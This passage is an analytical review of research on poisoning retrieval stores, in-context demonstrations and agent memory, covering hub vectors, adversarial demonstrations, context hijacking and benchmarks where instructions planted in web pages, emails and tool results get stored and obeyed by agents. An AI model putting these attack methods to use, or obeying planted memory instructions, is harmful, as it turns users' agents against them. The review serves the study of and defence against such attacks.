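They first tried the center of the whole database. With malicious vectors making up about 1% of the total, these took roughly 30% of the places in top-ten results. A little geometry shows why clusters work better. Let w be the typical squared distance from a vector to the center of its own cluster. Two vectors in that cluster are then about 2w apart. If the cluster's center is at a squared distance b from the center of the whole database, the vector is about w + b from that global center. So:

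- the local center, at w, beats a typical neighbor at 2w
- the global center, at w + b, beats a typical neighbor only if b is less than w

With w = 1 and b = 3, the squared distances are 1 to the local center, 2 to a typical neighbor and 4 to the global center. A collection that covers many subjects has widely separated clusters, so b is large and the global center isn't inside any cluster.

A center is less likely to be a vector's nearest neighbor as the number of other vectors grows, because any of them might be closer. This affects a global center more, since it has to be closer than everything else in the database, while a local center mainly has to be closer than the other vectors in its cluster. In tests on real embeddings with clusters of about 100 vectors, a local center was the nearest neighbor by cosine of more than 74% of vectors, for databases of 100 to 100,000 vectors. The global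 center's share fell as the database grew.

With more than 3,000 clusters and exact search, malicious vectors took 68–77% of top-ten places on HotpotQA, 47–58% on Natural Questions and 30–55% on MS MARCO, depending on the encoder. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe this as roughly 80% across datasets, which overstates the results. These tests ranked by cosine similarity, so vector length can't explain the results.

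In one check, they kept the number of malicious vectors the same but estimated each center from a single stored vector, which amounts to placing the malicious vectors on top of existing ones. The share of top-ten places fell below 2% on all three datasets because the malicious vectors were in the wrong positions.

HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages, so an attacker who adds 1% inserts about 52,000 vectors, or up to 17 for each cluster. This lets the attacker fill most of a top-ten list instead of one place in it. Zhong and colleagues inserted no more than 50 passages in most of their tests and counted success when just one reached the top 20, so the two sets of results measure different things.

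An attacker without access to the database can cluster questions from public datasets instead. This worked better in several cases, because questions resemble each other more than they resemble the documents that answer them. On a collection of 138 million documents, vectors based on these public questions took 81.5% of top-ten places, compared with 64.0% for vectors based on the collection itself. The method had limited effect on four of 14 datasets, in all of which queries and stored texts have very similar embeddings.

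### From a vector to a real text

In the black-hole attack, the attacker chooses the vector first and the text afterwards. This requires a system that accepts vectors from outside, for example by downloading a public dataset that includes embeddings. If the system computes its own embeddings, it doesn't use the planted vector, and the encoder determines where the harmful text lies in the embedding space.

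Attackers who can only submit text have a harder problem because the best position in embedding space may not correspond to any valid text, as Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) point out in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*. Attackers also can't try every possible passage, since a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ passages of 30 tokens.

Su and colleagues improved the search method and got a single passage into the top 20 for 80.9% of Natural Questions queries against the ANCE retriever. In the table above, a single passage succeeded against ANCE only 1% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from the test, because they ranked the passage against a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of all 2.7 million. The older search method also scored about 66% in that setting.

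Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, work with embeddings and translate the result back into text. They start from a document that already ranks well and look for different words with nearly the same embedding. Across six datasets, their documents reached the top ten for 32–50% of the queries they targeted, compared with 45–77% for the older word-by-word method. Each document took about two minutes to make, a quarter of the older method's time, and its text was far more predictable to a language model, which makes it harder to filter. But each one copies the position of an existing document, so it becomes a hub only if that document was already central.

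Large collections are a serious obstacle for text attacks. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested an earlier method with a few dozen planted documents and new questions on the same topic. The retriever returned at least one planted document for 90.8% of the questions when the collection held 10,000 documents, but for only 9.6% when it held 100,000.

They also looked at HNSW, a common index that links each vector to some of its neighbors and searches by following the links. Because it never scores most of the collection, it can miss a planted document that exact search would rank highly. With a million documents, HNSW lowered the retrieval rate of another earlier attack by 17.4 percentage points, even on the questions the attacker had prepared for. The black-hole attack's vectors, however, took slightly more places in the results under HNSW than under exact search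 in all nine combinations of dataset and encoder. A vector in the middle of a cluster is a near neighbor of many others, so more links probably lead to it.

Chen, Wang and Zhang designed planted documents that support each other in the index, without access to the encoder or the users' questions. In a collection of two million documents, the retriever returned at least one planted document for over 72% of questions, but the attack changed the final answer as intended in at most 31.3% of cases.

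### What hubs predict for demonstrations

*Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines demonstration retrieval as the same top-K selection, so the k-occurrence count applies unchanged. Because of hubness, one planted example could therefore be selected for many unrelated queries, and an attacker could arrange this without knowing what users will ask. I found no direct test of this prediction in a demonstration pool.

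A pool of labeled examples may hold thousands of entries instead of millions, which favors the attacker. The crafted texts that Chen, Wang and Zhang tested did far better in small collections. The black-hole attack also worked in very large collections, but the 1% of entries it used would be only 100 examples in a pool of 10,000.

The contents of the pool favor the defender because a demonstration retriever usually compares like with like, such as a new hotel review with stored hotel reviews. Document search, by contrast, matches short questions to long passages, and caption search matches text to images. Demonstration retrieval more closely resembles the image-to-image test, where planted hubs rarely ranked first, and the four datasets on which borrowed questions worked poorly. I expect that universal hubs in demonstration pools exist but are much weaker than the one that attracted 21,000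 captions. A concept-specific hub, such as one aimed at complaints about one hotel chain, looks more promising for an attacker.

A hub fills only one demonstration slot per prompt, so the attacker also needs either several hubs or one example that influences the model far more than the other demonstrations do.

A central example may even be at a disadvantage at the reading stage. Being central helps when there are many dimensions, but Gao and Gao found that attention keys in their two-class tasks needed only one, which separated the classes. A middle position on a single axis has no special advantage, as with the point at 5.5. A dot product gives the highest scores to keys far out on the query's side of the axis. A vague sentence halfway between praise and complaint might therefore be selected for many different reviews and then get little attention from the heads that read it.

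## Single crafted demonstrations that control the prediction

An attacker who can write into the prompt doesn't need a hub, so the attack depends on how far one demonstration can move the answer. In a simplified kind of attention, one demonstration can move it anywhere. Language models are harder to control, and most experiments on them alter every demonstration in the prompt.

### Why one example is enough for linear attention

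*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict numbers. Each example in the prompt pairs a vector x with a number y, its label, according to a hidden rule. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The prompt ends with an unlabeled query vector q.

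Their first model has one layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. Under one method of training, most terms in the layer's output stay at zero, which leaves

prediction = (1/M) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · Wq)

Here M is the number of examples and W is a learned matrix. The product xᵢ · Wq measures how well example i matches the query. The model multiplies each example's label by this product and averages the results.

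Suppose an attacker replaces one example with a pair (x′, y′) and wants the prediction t. If the terms from the honest examples add up to S, the attacker needs

y′ (x′ · Wq) = Mt − S

The right side is a single number, and the attacker can reach it in two ways:

- Keep an ordinary vector x′ and choose the label y′ = (Mt − S) / (x′ · Wq). This works unless the match is exactly zero, which has probability zero for random vectors.
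- Keep any label y′ other than zero, point x′ in the direction of Wq, and adjust its length until the product is right.

So an attacker can always force the prediction while keeping either the vector or the label ordinary. Anwar and colleagues prove that this holds at every point in training, whichever example the attacker replaces.

With four identical examples, each with match 1 and label 2, the prediction is the average of match times label, which is 2. To raise it to 10, the attacker needs one example whose product is 4 × 10 − 6 = 34, because the other three add up to 6. Changing that example's label to 34 gives (2 + 2 + 2 + 34) / 4 = 10. The attacker could also leave the label at 2 and lengthen the vector until its match is 17. Adding unaltered examples raises the required product but doesn't prevent the attack. With 100 examples in total and a match of 1, the label would have to be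 802.

The attacker has to know W, the query and the other examples to hit the target exactly. If a different query matches the honest examples equally well but the planted one only half as well, the label of 34 contributes 17 and the prediction is 5.75.

Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the method the model learns, which amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples. That step does not identify and remove outliers.

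### What softmax and bounded labels change

Softmax weights add up to 1, so the output of softmax attention is an average that can't fall outside the range of the values. This bound offers little protection if the labels can be any number. With four equal scores, softmax gives each example a quarter of the weight, and a label of 34 still produces an output of 10. Limiting the labels doesn't protect linear attention either, because the attacker can lengthen the vector instead.

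The two limits together bound the prediction. If no label can exceed 10 and the honest labels are all 2, a planted label of 10 with 90% of the weight gives a prediction of 9.2, and no attack can push it above 10.

Labels in a classification task are bounded in this way. A demonstration can have the label "positive", but it can't have 34 times that label, so the attacker has to win attention. By the attention-share formula, one planted example that outscores each of n honest ones by a margin s gets e^s / (e^s + n) of the weight. Setting this to 90% gives

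s = ln(9n)

The margin is about 4.3 against 8 honest examples and 7.0 against 128.

Ordinary similarity doesn't produce margins this large in the models that Gao and Gao studied. Single reading heads favored the matching class only slightly, and the scores of individual labels typically varied by about 0.5. A planted sentence of exactly the right class would therefore produce a margin far below 4.3. Normalizing queries and keys, as Qwen3-4B does, limits the scores, but not necessarily enough to prevent large margins. In a head with 128 dimensions, the highest possible score is about 11 before learned scaling factors, so a margin of 7 is still possible.

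Controlling one head wouldn't be enough to control the prediction. In Qwen3-4B, no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Gao and Gao also show that the upper limit on a head's direct contribution is proportional to its attention to the labels. If a head already gives the labels 60% of its attention, raising that to 100% lifts the limit by only two thirds. In the linear model, by contrast, a single match can grow without limit.

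### Why linear filtering resists better

Yan and Van Roy proved that linear collaborative filtering limits the average damage from fake profiles. This doesn't conflict with the fragility of linear attention, because "linear" means different things in the two cases. In Yan and Van Roy's systems, it refers to averaging an honest model with a manipulated one. Both models output probabilities, so a small share of fake profiles can add only a small amount to any prediction.

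Linear attention is linear in the labels, so doubling an example's label doubles its contribution. Dividing by M doesn't cap how much any one example can contribute. If the designers limited every term yᵢ(xᵢ · Wq) to between −B and B, replacing one example could move the prediction by at most 2B/M. In the four-example case, a cap of 2 would let the attacker lower the prediction from 2 to 1 but not raise it.

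The filters are therefore resistant because contributions to them are bounded. Linearity doesn't explain the resistance, since ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is also linear in the labels and, according to Anwar and colleagues, has much the same weakness as linear attention.

### Experiments on small trained transformers

Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on the same task, using vectors of 20 numbers and prompts of 40 examples. These models use softmax attention in several layers, but they process only numbers, not text. The researchers attacked them by changing one or more examples in the prompt to bring the prediction close to a target. They measured success mainly by the average squared difference between the prediction and the target over 1,000 prompts.

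In an eight-layer model, changing the vector of a single example could bring the prediction very close to the target. Getting there by changing only labels usually required altering several examples. Changing both the vector and the label of an example worked slightly better than changing only the vector.

This suggests that the GPT-2-style models resist false labels better than the linear model, which one label is enough to control. But the same kind of search also had trouble controlling ordinary least squares through one label, even though a large enough label almost always works there, so some of the apparent resistance may come from the limits of the search.

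Longer prompts made the models more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but length made hardly any difference when the altered share was fixed. The attention-share formula predicts this pattern because it depends on the ratio of planted to honest examples. A plain average predicts it too, so the result only weakly supports softmax matching. Anwar and colleagues also trained a separate model for each prompt length, so the comparison is between different models.

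Attacks made for one model worked well on another when the models had three or six layers and differed only in their random starting weights. They worked progressively less well between larger models, although the models were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. Attacks calculated from the linear theorem made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but didn't make them produce the chosen number.

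Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can learn different methods from the same training recipe. They add that the models might instead use different versions of one method, which their tests can't distinguish.

An attacker would therefore do best with a copy of the exact model. Similarly, the poisoned passages in the previous section almost never worked on other encoders. This poor transfer between models is compatible with the retrieval picture, because each model could match queries with examples in its own space, but it rules out a simple version in which one crafted example is close to the query for every model.

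### True statements and deeper models

An attacker may be able to change a model's answer without writing anything false. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, describe a case in which GPT-2 correctly names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport, but answers "basketball" after enough repetitions of a statement that he is bad at basketball. The smallest version they tested, with 12 layers, changed its answer after two repetitions, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven.

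The theory represents sentences as points on either side of a boundary between two classes. The attacker repeats one example that lies right at the boundary, as close to the query as possible while still correctly belonging to the other class. In retrieval terms, it is the query's best match among correctly labeled examples of that class.

Li and colleagues show that a linear-attention model with L layers can perform L steps of gradient descent on the examples, starting from what it learned in training. They then work out the best step size, which gets smaller as the number of layers or the length of the training prompts grows. If the training prompts had n examples and the attacker repeats the crafted example N times in d dimensions, the error rate is at most, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

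c₁ − c₂ (1 − Nd/(nL))^L

More repetitions raise this limit, while more layers and longer training prompts lower it. In tests on small linear-attention models, deeper models did resist more repetitions.

However, depth matters much less in the formula than in the GPT-2 example. As L grows, the expression in the formula approaches e^(−Nd/n), which doesn't depend on depth. If the expression is held at one half, going from 12 layers to 36 allows only about 2% more repetitions, whereas the largest GPT-2 version withstood several times as many as the smallest. The three versions also differ in width and total size, which may explain more of the gap than depth does.

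Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from extra layers. Their result probably differs from Li and colleagues' because the two studies allow the attacker different options. Li and colleagues' attacker has to use correctly labeled points, while Anwar and colleagues' attacker can choose any vector and can compensate for a more resistant model by choosing a more extreme vector.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also limits the attacker, by capping how far the examples may shift the task. It proves, for linear but not softmax attention, that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. The number of extra examples needed to maintain performance grows with the square of the shift. Tests on 21 pretrained models from five families showed the same general trend, with smaller gains in very deep models.

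### Altered demonstrations in language models

An attacker working with text has to find words that have the desired effect, and can't just lengthen a vector. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) tried this on film reviews in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*. They aimed to make the model answer "positive" every time by adding a few words to the text of every demonstration, while leaving the labels and the query unchanged. The attack used the model's gradients, which an outsider normally can't see. The table shows LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on negative reviews from two datasets, before and after the attack.

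| Demonstrations, all altered | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% → 73.4% | 91.9% → 87.8% |
| 4 | 91.6% → 8.2% | 95.7% → 33.8% |
| 8 | 81.0% → 0% | 91.4% → 0% |

The model called nearly every review positive when given eight altered demonstrations, but the attack mostly failed with two. Two were enough to affect some older models, lowering accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews from 86.3% to 0.4% for LLaMA-7b and from 76.4% to 37.8% for LLaMA-13b.

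Zhou and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make a model easier to hijack. But every demonstration they added also contained adversarial words, so the model had no more clean examples to rely on. Their results support the much less surprising conclusion that adding adversarial text makes the attack more effective.

The same problem affects advICL, an attack from *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2023). It makes small changes to the spelling or wording of demonstrations, keeps each one close to its original meaning, and leaves the labels and the query unchanged. The attacker sees the model's output probabilities but not its weights. The attack counts as successful if it changes a correct answer to any wrong one, so its success rate doesn't measure control over which answer the model gives.

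On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, advICL's success rate against LLaMA-7B was 59.4% with one demonstration, 91.3% with four and 97.7% with eight. The rate rose with the number of demonstrations in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, advICL could edit every demonstration, so a longer prompt gave it more words to try, and it kept trying until one edit worked or it ran out of attempts. In Anwar and colleagues' tests with a fixed number of altered examples, longer prompts helped the model resist the attack.

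Neither of these experiments puts one crafted demonstration among clean ones. In advICL's one-demonstration test, the altered example was the only one in the prompt, so the model had no other examples to attend to.

### One wrong demonstration among honest ones

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested prompts with up to eight demonstrations, one of which was wrong. They didn't optimize the wording of the wrong one. In one task, the model had to infer which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for, and one demonstration used a different operation from the rest. In the other, it learned invented words for real concepts. Without demonstrations, the models couldn't do better than chance at either task.

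One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. In the arithmetic task, when a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the planted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. If the task allowed three operations, a model choosing at random between the two wrong ones would follow the planted rule half the time, so these rates are high but less extreme than they look.

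Counting labels doesn't predict such a large effect. If all eight demonstrations scored equally, the wrong one would get 12.5% of the attention on demonstrations. Its score would have to be 1.9 higher than the others' for it to get as much attention as the other seven combined. But it matches the query no better than the others do, because all eight are the same kind of arithmetic problem.

Jiao and colleagues looked for attention heads that could explain the failures. For each head, they measured how much attention it gave to a demonstration and how much its output changed when that demonstration became wrong. If heads read the wrong rule directly from the demonstration, the change in output should be roughly the attention weight times the change in the value, so the outputs of heads that attend more should usually change more. The two measures were only weakly correlated.

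One possible reason is that other positions in the prompt pick up the wrong rule in early layers and pass it on. But the measurement was rough because Jiao and colleagues averaged attention over all the words of a demonstration instead of measuring attention to the answer alone. Some heads' outputs may also be more sensitive than others to any change.

Disabling the heads that seemed most responsible, five to ten at a time, improved accuracy by as much as 11% relative to its level with the wrong demonstration, while disabling random heads lowered it. But the improvement was below 5% in 18 of 24 tests, so these heads cause only part of the problem.

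Of the 20 late-layer heads in Qwen3-4B that shifted most toward the wrong rule in each task, ten were the same whether the demonstrations concerned sums or invented words. These ten heads seem to handle conflicting rules in general.

### Whether the attacks depend on matching

In the retrieval picture, a planted demonstration works by getting a high attention score, and it gets that score by resembling the user's input. The second claim would make recommender attacks a useful guide, but it doesn't follow from the first. A dot product between a query and a key can be large for reasons that have little to do with similarity.

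Zhou and colleagues' results are hard to explain by resemblance. They found the added words using only two reviews, and the words then worked on 1,000 others. A negative review should match negative demonstrations better than positive ones, but the model answered "positive" anyway. The added words might still get high scores from every query by matching something all queries share, which would make them the reading-stage equivalent of a hub.

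Some evidence supports this kind of attention capture. Zhou and colleagues show one prompt in which the largest attention weights were on the added words. A single prompt can't establish a general mechanism, and the weights don't show what information the heads moved. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied a different kind of attack and found that adversarial text dominated the attention output just before the answer. Text that worked on a wider range of requests dominated it more strongly.

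The advICL results partly suggest the opposite. Edits made for one input were much less effective on others. With eight demonstrations, they reduced LLaMA-7B's accuracy on new DBpedia inputs by 33% in relative terms, and slightly improved accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Edits prepared on 15 inputs at once caused relative reductions of 72% on DBpedia but only 10% on RTE. Much of the effect therefore depends on the particular input, as it would if matching were involved.

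But these edits barely changed what the demonstrations meant. In Gao and Gao's tests, the exact sentence hardly mattered on average as long as its class stayed the same. If LLaMA-7B's heads behave the same way, correcting or misspelling a word should hardly matter either. An attacker who searches through many edits can find unusually harmful ones, so the average doesn't rule out matching, but it does make resemblance in meaning an unlikely explanation.

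Capturing attention probably contributes to some of these attacks, while resemblance to the user's input seems to matter much less than it does for a retriever. Planted text could also change the attention keys of the honest demonstrations, the model's representation of the query, or the task it infers. Jiao and colleagues' results fit a change in the inferred task especially well, because the wrong demonstration changed the operation the model applied even though it resembled the query no more than the other demonstrations did.

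Gao and Gao's method could settle much of this. Researchers could copy only the keys from an attacked prompt into a clean one and measure how far the prediction shifts toward the wrong answer, then repeat this with the values and the query vectors. If the planted demonstration's keys produced most of the effect, the attack would work by drawing attention to that demonstration; if the query vectors did, it would work by changing what the model matches against the keys. None of these attack papers reports that test.

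## Poisoned example stores and agent memory

An attacker who can only add entries to a store must get the retriever to pick a planted demonstration, and that demonstration must then change the model's answer. A hub can reach the prompt without changing the answer. Much of the recent research on such attacks concerns AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser and keep a memory of past work.

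### Multiplying the stages

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on agent memory as retrieval followed by imitation. In this account, each memory pairs a past request with its solution. The agent ranks memories by cosine similarity to the new request and puts the top K in the prompt.

Many agents also filter or rewrite what they store, which adds a step before retrieval. The chance of success is then

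P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

Three hypothetical attacks show how this works:

| Attack | Stored | Retrieved | Followed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent at retrieval, weak at persuasion | 90% | 95% | 5% | 4% |
| Weak at retrieval, excellent at persuasion | 90% | 5% | 95% | 4% |
| Mediocre throughout | 60% | 60% | 60% | 22% |

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate is measured on entries that passed the previous step. Combining the best retrieval rate from one experiment with the best persuasion rate from another could badly overstate the danger, because wording that helps at one step may hurt at the other.

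### Retrieved demonstrations under attack

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested whether retrieving demonstrations makes a model easier or harder to attack. They gave LLaMA-2-7B either randomly chosen demonstrations or ones a retriever picked for the input. The retrievers were the word-matching method BM25 and two embedding models, SBERT and Instructor. The model classified the sentiment of reviews in three of the six datasets, judged whether one sentence follows from another in two, and sorted questions by type in one, TREC.

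Three of their seven attacks changed the spelling or wording of the test input. Three others changed the demonstrations. One of these used the advICL edits that Wang and colleagues had introduced, and the other two used different versions of label swapping. The seventh attack replaced half of the pool with off-topic examples. The table shows the average share of the model's normal accuracy lost to each attack.

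| Attack | Random examples | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the test input (average of three) | 59.0% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| advICL edits to demonstrations | 24.1% | 27.7% | 31.5% | 31.3% |
| Swap-Labels | 88.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
| Swap-Labels (Fix) | 59.8% | 53.0% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| Off-topic examples in the pool | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 5.2% |

Yu and colleagues report that retrieval lowered the success rate of attacks on test inputs by 4.87 percentage points but raised that of attacks on demonstrations by about 2 points. They suggest that related examples help the model when the input is garbled, but that the model relies on them too much when someone has altered them.

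The first effect is consistent across the retrievers, but the second is weaker than the summary implies. The change in average success across the three demonstration attacks ranges from a fall of 0.5 points with BM25 to a rise of 1.5 with SBERT. Retrieval clearly made the advICL edits more effective, but it made the second version of label swapping less effective, largely because that attack's success on TREC fell from 40.6% to 10% or less.

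Yu and colleagues also tested kNN-ICL, which stores the model's output for each training example and lets the nearest stored examples vote on the answer. It lost 77.2% of its accuracy under the advICL edits, about three times as much as was lost with random examples. They think small edits move an example far enough in the space of stored outputs to change which neighbors vote. kNN-ICL, which retrieves more explicitly, was therefore more vulnerable to these edits, though it resisted the first version of label swapping better than the other methods did.

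These experiments don't test whether a planted entry can outrank legitimate ones in retrieval and then mislead the model. The demonstration attacks altered examples that were already going into the prompt, and the off-topic examples were not written to rank highly in retrieval.

Later work covers more kinds of attacks and models. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues choose changes to demonstrations based on how they affect the model's internal states, and their tests include GPT-4. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies attacks on models that learn from rows of a table, and tries to protect them by changing only the examples they receive. The 2026 studies of agent memory come closer to testing the whole chain.

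### How agents write and retrieve memory

An agent's prompt usually disappears when a session ends, so anything it needs later has to go into long-term memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways this happens:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- A standing rule in its system prompt tells it to save useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
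- The agent summarizes its history when the prompt gets too long or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

In each case, text from a web page or an email can end up in memory, and the agent may later treat that text as its own knowledge.

Agents also differ in how they retrieve memories. Some search by embedding similarity, some follow links between notes or facts, and some load the same memory into every session. Agents of the last kind don't select among stored entries, so the behavior of a two-tower retriever can't be used to predict which entries will reach the model.

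The type of stored content also matters. A planted instruction or false fact, such as a wrong email address for a colleague, works if the agent acts on it. A false record of a past task works if the agent imitates it, so it is a demonstration. Most of the 2026 studies plant facts and instructions. Their findings about retrieval are relevant to demonstrations, but a model that follows a stored instruction may not copy a stored example.

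### Commands, facts and false precedents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases that includes both kinds of content. The attacker controls only outside material that the agent reads, and doesn't know which model the agent uses or what its memory holds. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. After the agent read the planted text, they checked whether the text's message was in memory. They then started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's behavior had changed.

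The paper gives the second rate only for cases in which the first step succeeded. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that worked:

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | Then influenced | Both | Hermes: stored | Then influenced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a common user reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
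| Claim repeated across inputs | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a successful task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Task that produces a harmful skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, the waiting command got into memory almost four times as often as the direct one, but their overall success was nearly the same. Judged by storage alone, the waiting command would look much more effective.

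Hermes loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. Much of the difference between the agents may therefore come from how easily stored text reaches the prompt. MPBench's results don't show whether OpenClaw's rates are low because it rarely retrieves the memories or because it rarely acts on them, since the benchmark's second measure combines the two steps.

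The false record most resembles a planted demonstration, and Hermes was less likely to act on it than on any other stored content. It followed commands about two and a half times as often as it acted on the false record. The cases differ in more than form, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that success rates for planted instructions overestimate how well planted examples would work.

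### Memory that rewrites what it stores

Some memory systems extract the important points from a conversation and reword them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, in personal, medical and financial agents that each started with 2,000 honest memories. The attacker can talk to the agent or leave text where the agent will read it, but can't edit its memory directly. The attacker plants one harmful statement tied to a trigger, an unusual phrase that must also appear in the later request.

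They reran two earlier attacks for comparison. AgentPoison pairs harmful content with a trigger optimized for retrieval, and MINJA plants chains of reasoning that lead to wrong answers. The table gives the range of success rates across agents and memory systems.

| Attack | Text stored word for word | Text extracted and reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 0–31% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 1–26% |
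| MemPoison's trigger, simply attached to the content | 48–91% | 0–18% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 77–95% |

In the third row's attack, Mem0 stored both the trigger and the harmful content in about half of the attempts, but the poisoned memory never ranked first for a later request. Wang, Yang and colleagues explain that the system tends to save the two parts as separate entries, so the request matches the trigger without retrieving the harmful content. The full attack words them as one connected statement, which the system is more likely to keep together.

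Rewriting may especially disrupt planted demonstrations. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, and an extractor can drop steps or scatter them over several entries, leaving the model no complete example to imitate. However, these results come from reruns by researchers who were proposing a rival attack and had to adapt AgentPoison to a setting it wasn't designed for. The older attacks might do better with more tuning.

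The choice of model mattered most when the model controlled what went into memory. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from retrieved memories, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. On Hermes, where Claude also decided what to store, only 20% of attempts reached memory and 12% succeeded. With GPT-5.4 on Hermes, 83% of attempts reached memory, and the attack succeeded 71% of the time. The Hermes test used a different kind of planted statement, so the two Claude figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Claude may be much better at rejecting a suspicious claim when deciding what to store than when answering from memory.

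### Attacks through email and tool results

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied an attacker who could only send emails and calendar invitations. They tested 16 scenarios on five memory designs with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. About 98% of the planted messages reached memory, and planted memories changed the agent's behavior about 60% of the time. Agents using those two models retrieved the planted memory in about 94% of tests.

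The planted memory was easy to retrieve in this setup. The legitimate memories covered a simulated five-day workweek, so there were few others to retrieve instead, and each test used the kind of request the attacker had targeted.

One of the five designs, ExpeL, stores records of past attempts as examples for later tasks. It was the least affected, with rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because ExpeL treats memories as earlier examples and not as authoritative facts. That would fit the low rate for false records in MPBench, but it doesn't easily explain why ExpeL followed a standard prompt injection, which gives the agent explicit orders, 92% of the time, when most of the other designs almost never did. Their main attack also planted facts and polite requests, which are poorly suited to a memory of past attempts, so a false record of a successful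 attempt would be a fairer test.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) separates storage, retrieval and behavior more fully. The researchers put one harmful instruction into one tool result, then had the agent carry out a series of ordinary tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with an unoptimized instruction and tasks all from the same area, such as banking or travel.

| Memory system | Runs in which it was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected |
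|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

Graphiti and A-MEM stored the instruction equally often, and the model obeyed it equally often once it appeared. Almost all of the difference between them comes from retrieval. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out.

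They then had another model repeatedly rewrite the instruction, using feedback from practice runs. For Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the rate at which the agent followed the retrieved instruction rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. The share of later tasks affected tripled to 46.3%. An attacker who had optimized only for similarity to future requests would have missed most of that gain.

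Competition from benign memories weakened the attack. In a test that mixed tasks from several areas, the researchers first loaded about 50 earlier conversations into memory. Letta still stored the optimized instruction in 96% of runs, but retrieved it for only 7.9% of later tasks and never acted on it. A-MEM retrieved it for 38.0% of tasks and acted on it in 4.7%. Results from a nearly empty memory can therefore be a poor guide to how well the attack would work on an agent that someone has used for months.

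### Planting the same thing many times

Shilling research predicts that many copies of a malicious entry help an attacker. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that depends on such copies. Their agents, running on Gemini-2.5-Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash, visited a poisoned web page in 300 rounds of tasks and then worked on unrelated tasks. The attack left about 240 copies in a store of 3,000 entries, and about 23 of the top 50 retrieved entries were malicious.

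The copies made up roughly 8% of the store, so a random pick of 50 entries would have included about four. The retriever returned almost six times that many. This supports the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of copies, because the attack also surrounds the planted text with varied sentences meant to match many kinds of request. Simpler attacks left about 100 copies and did worse, but their wording differed too.

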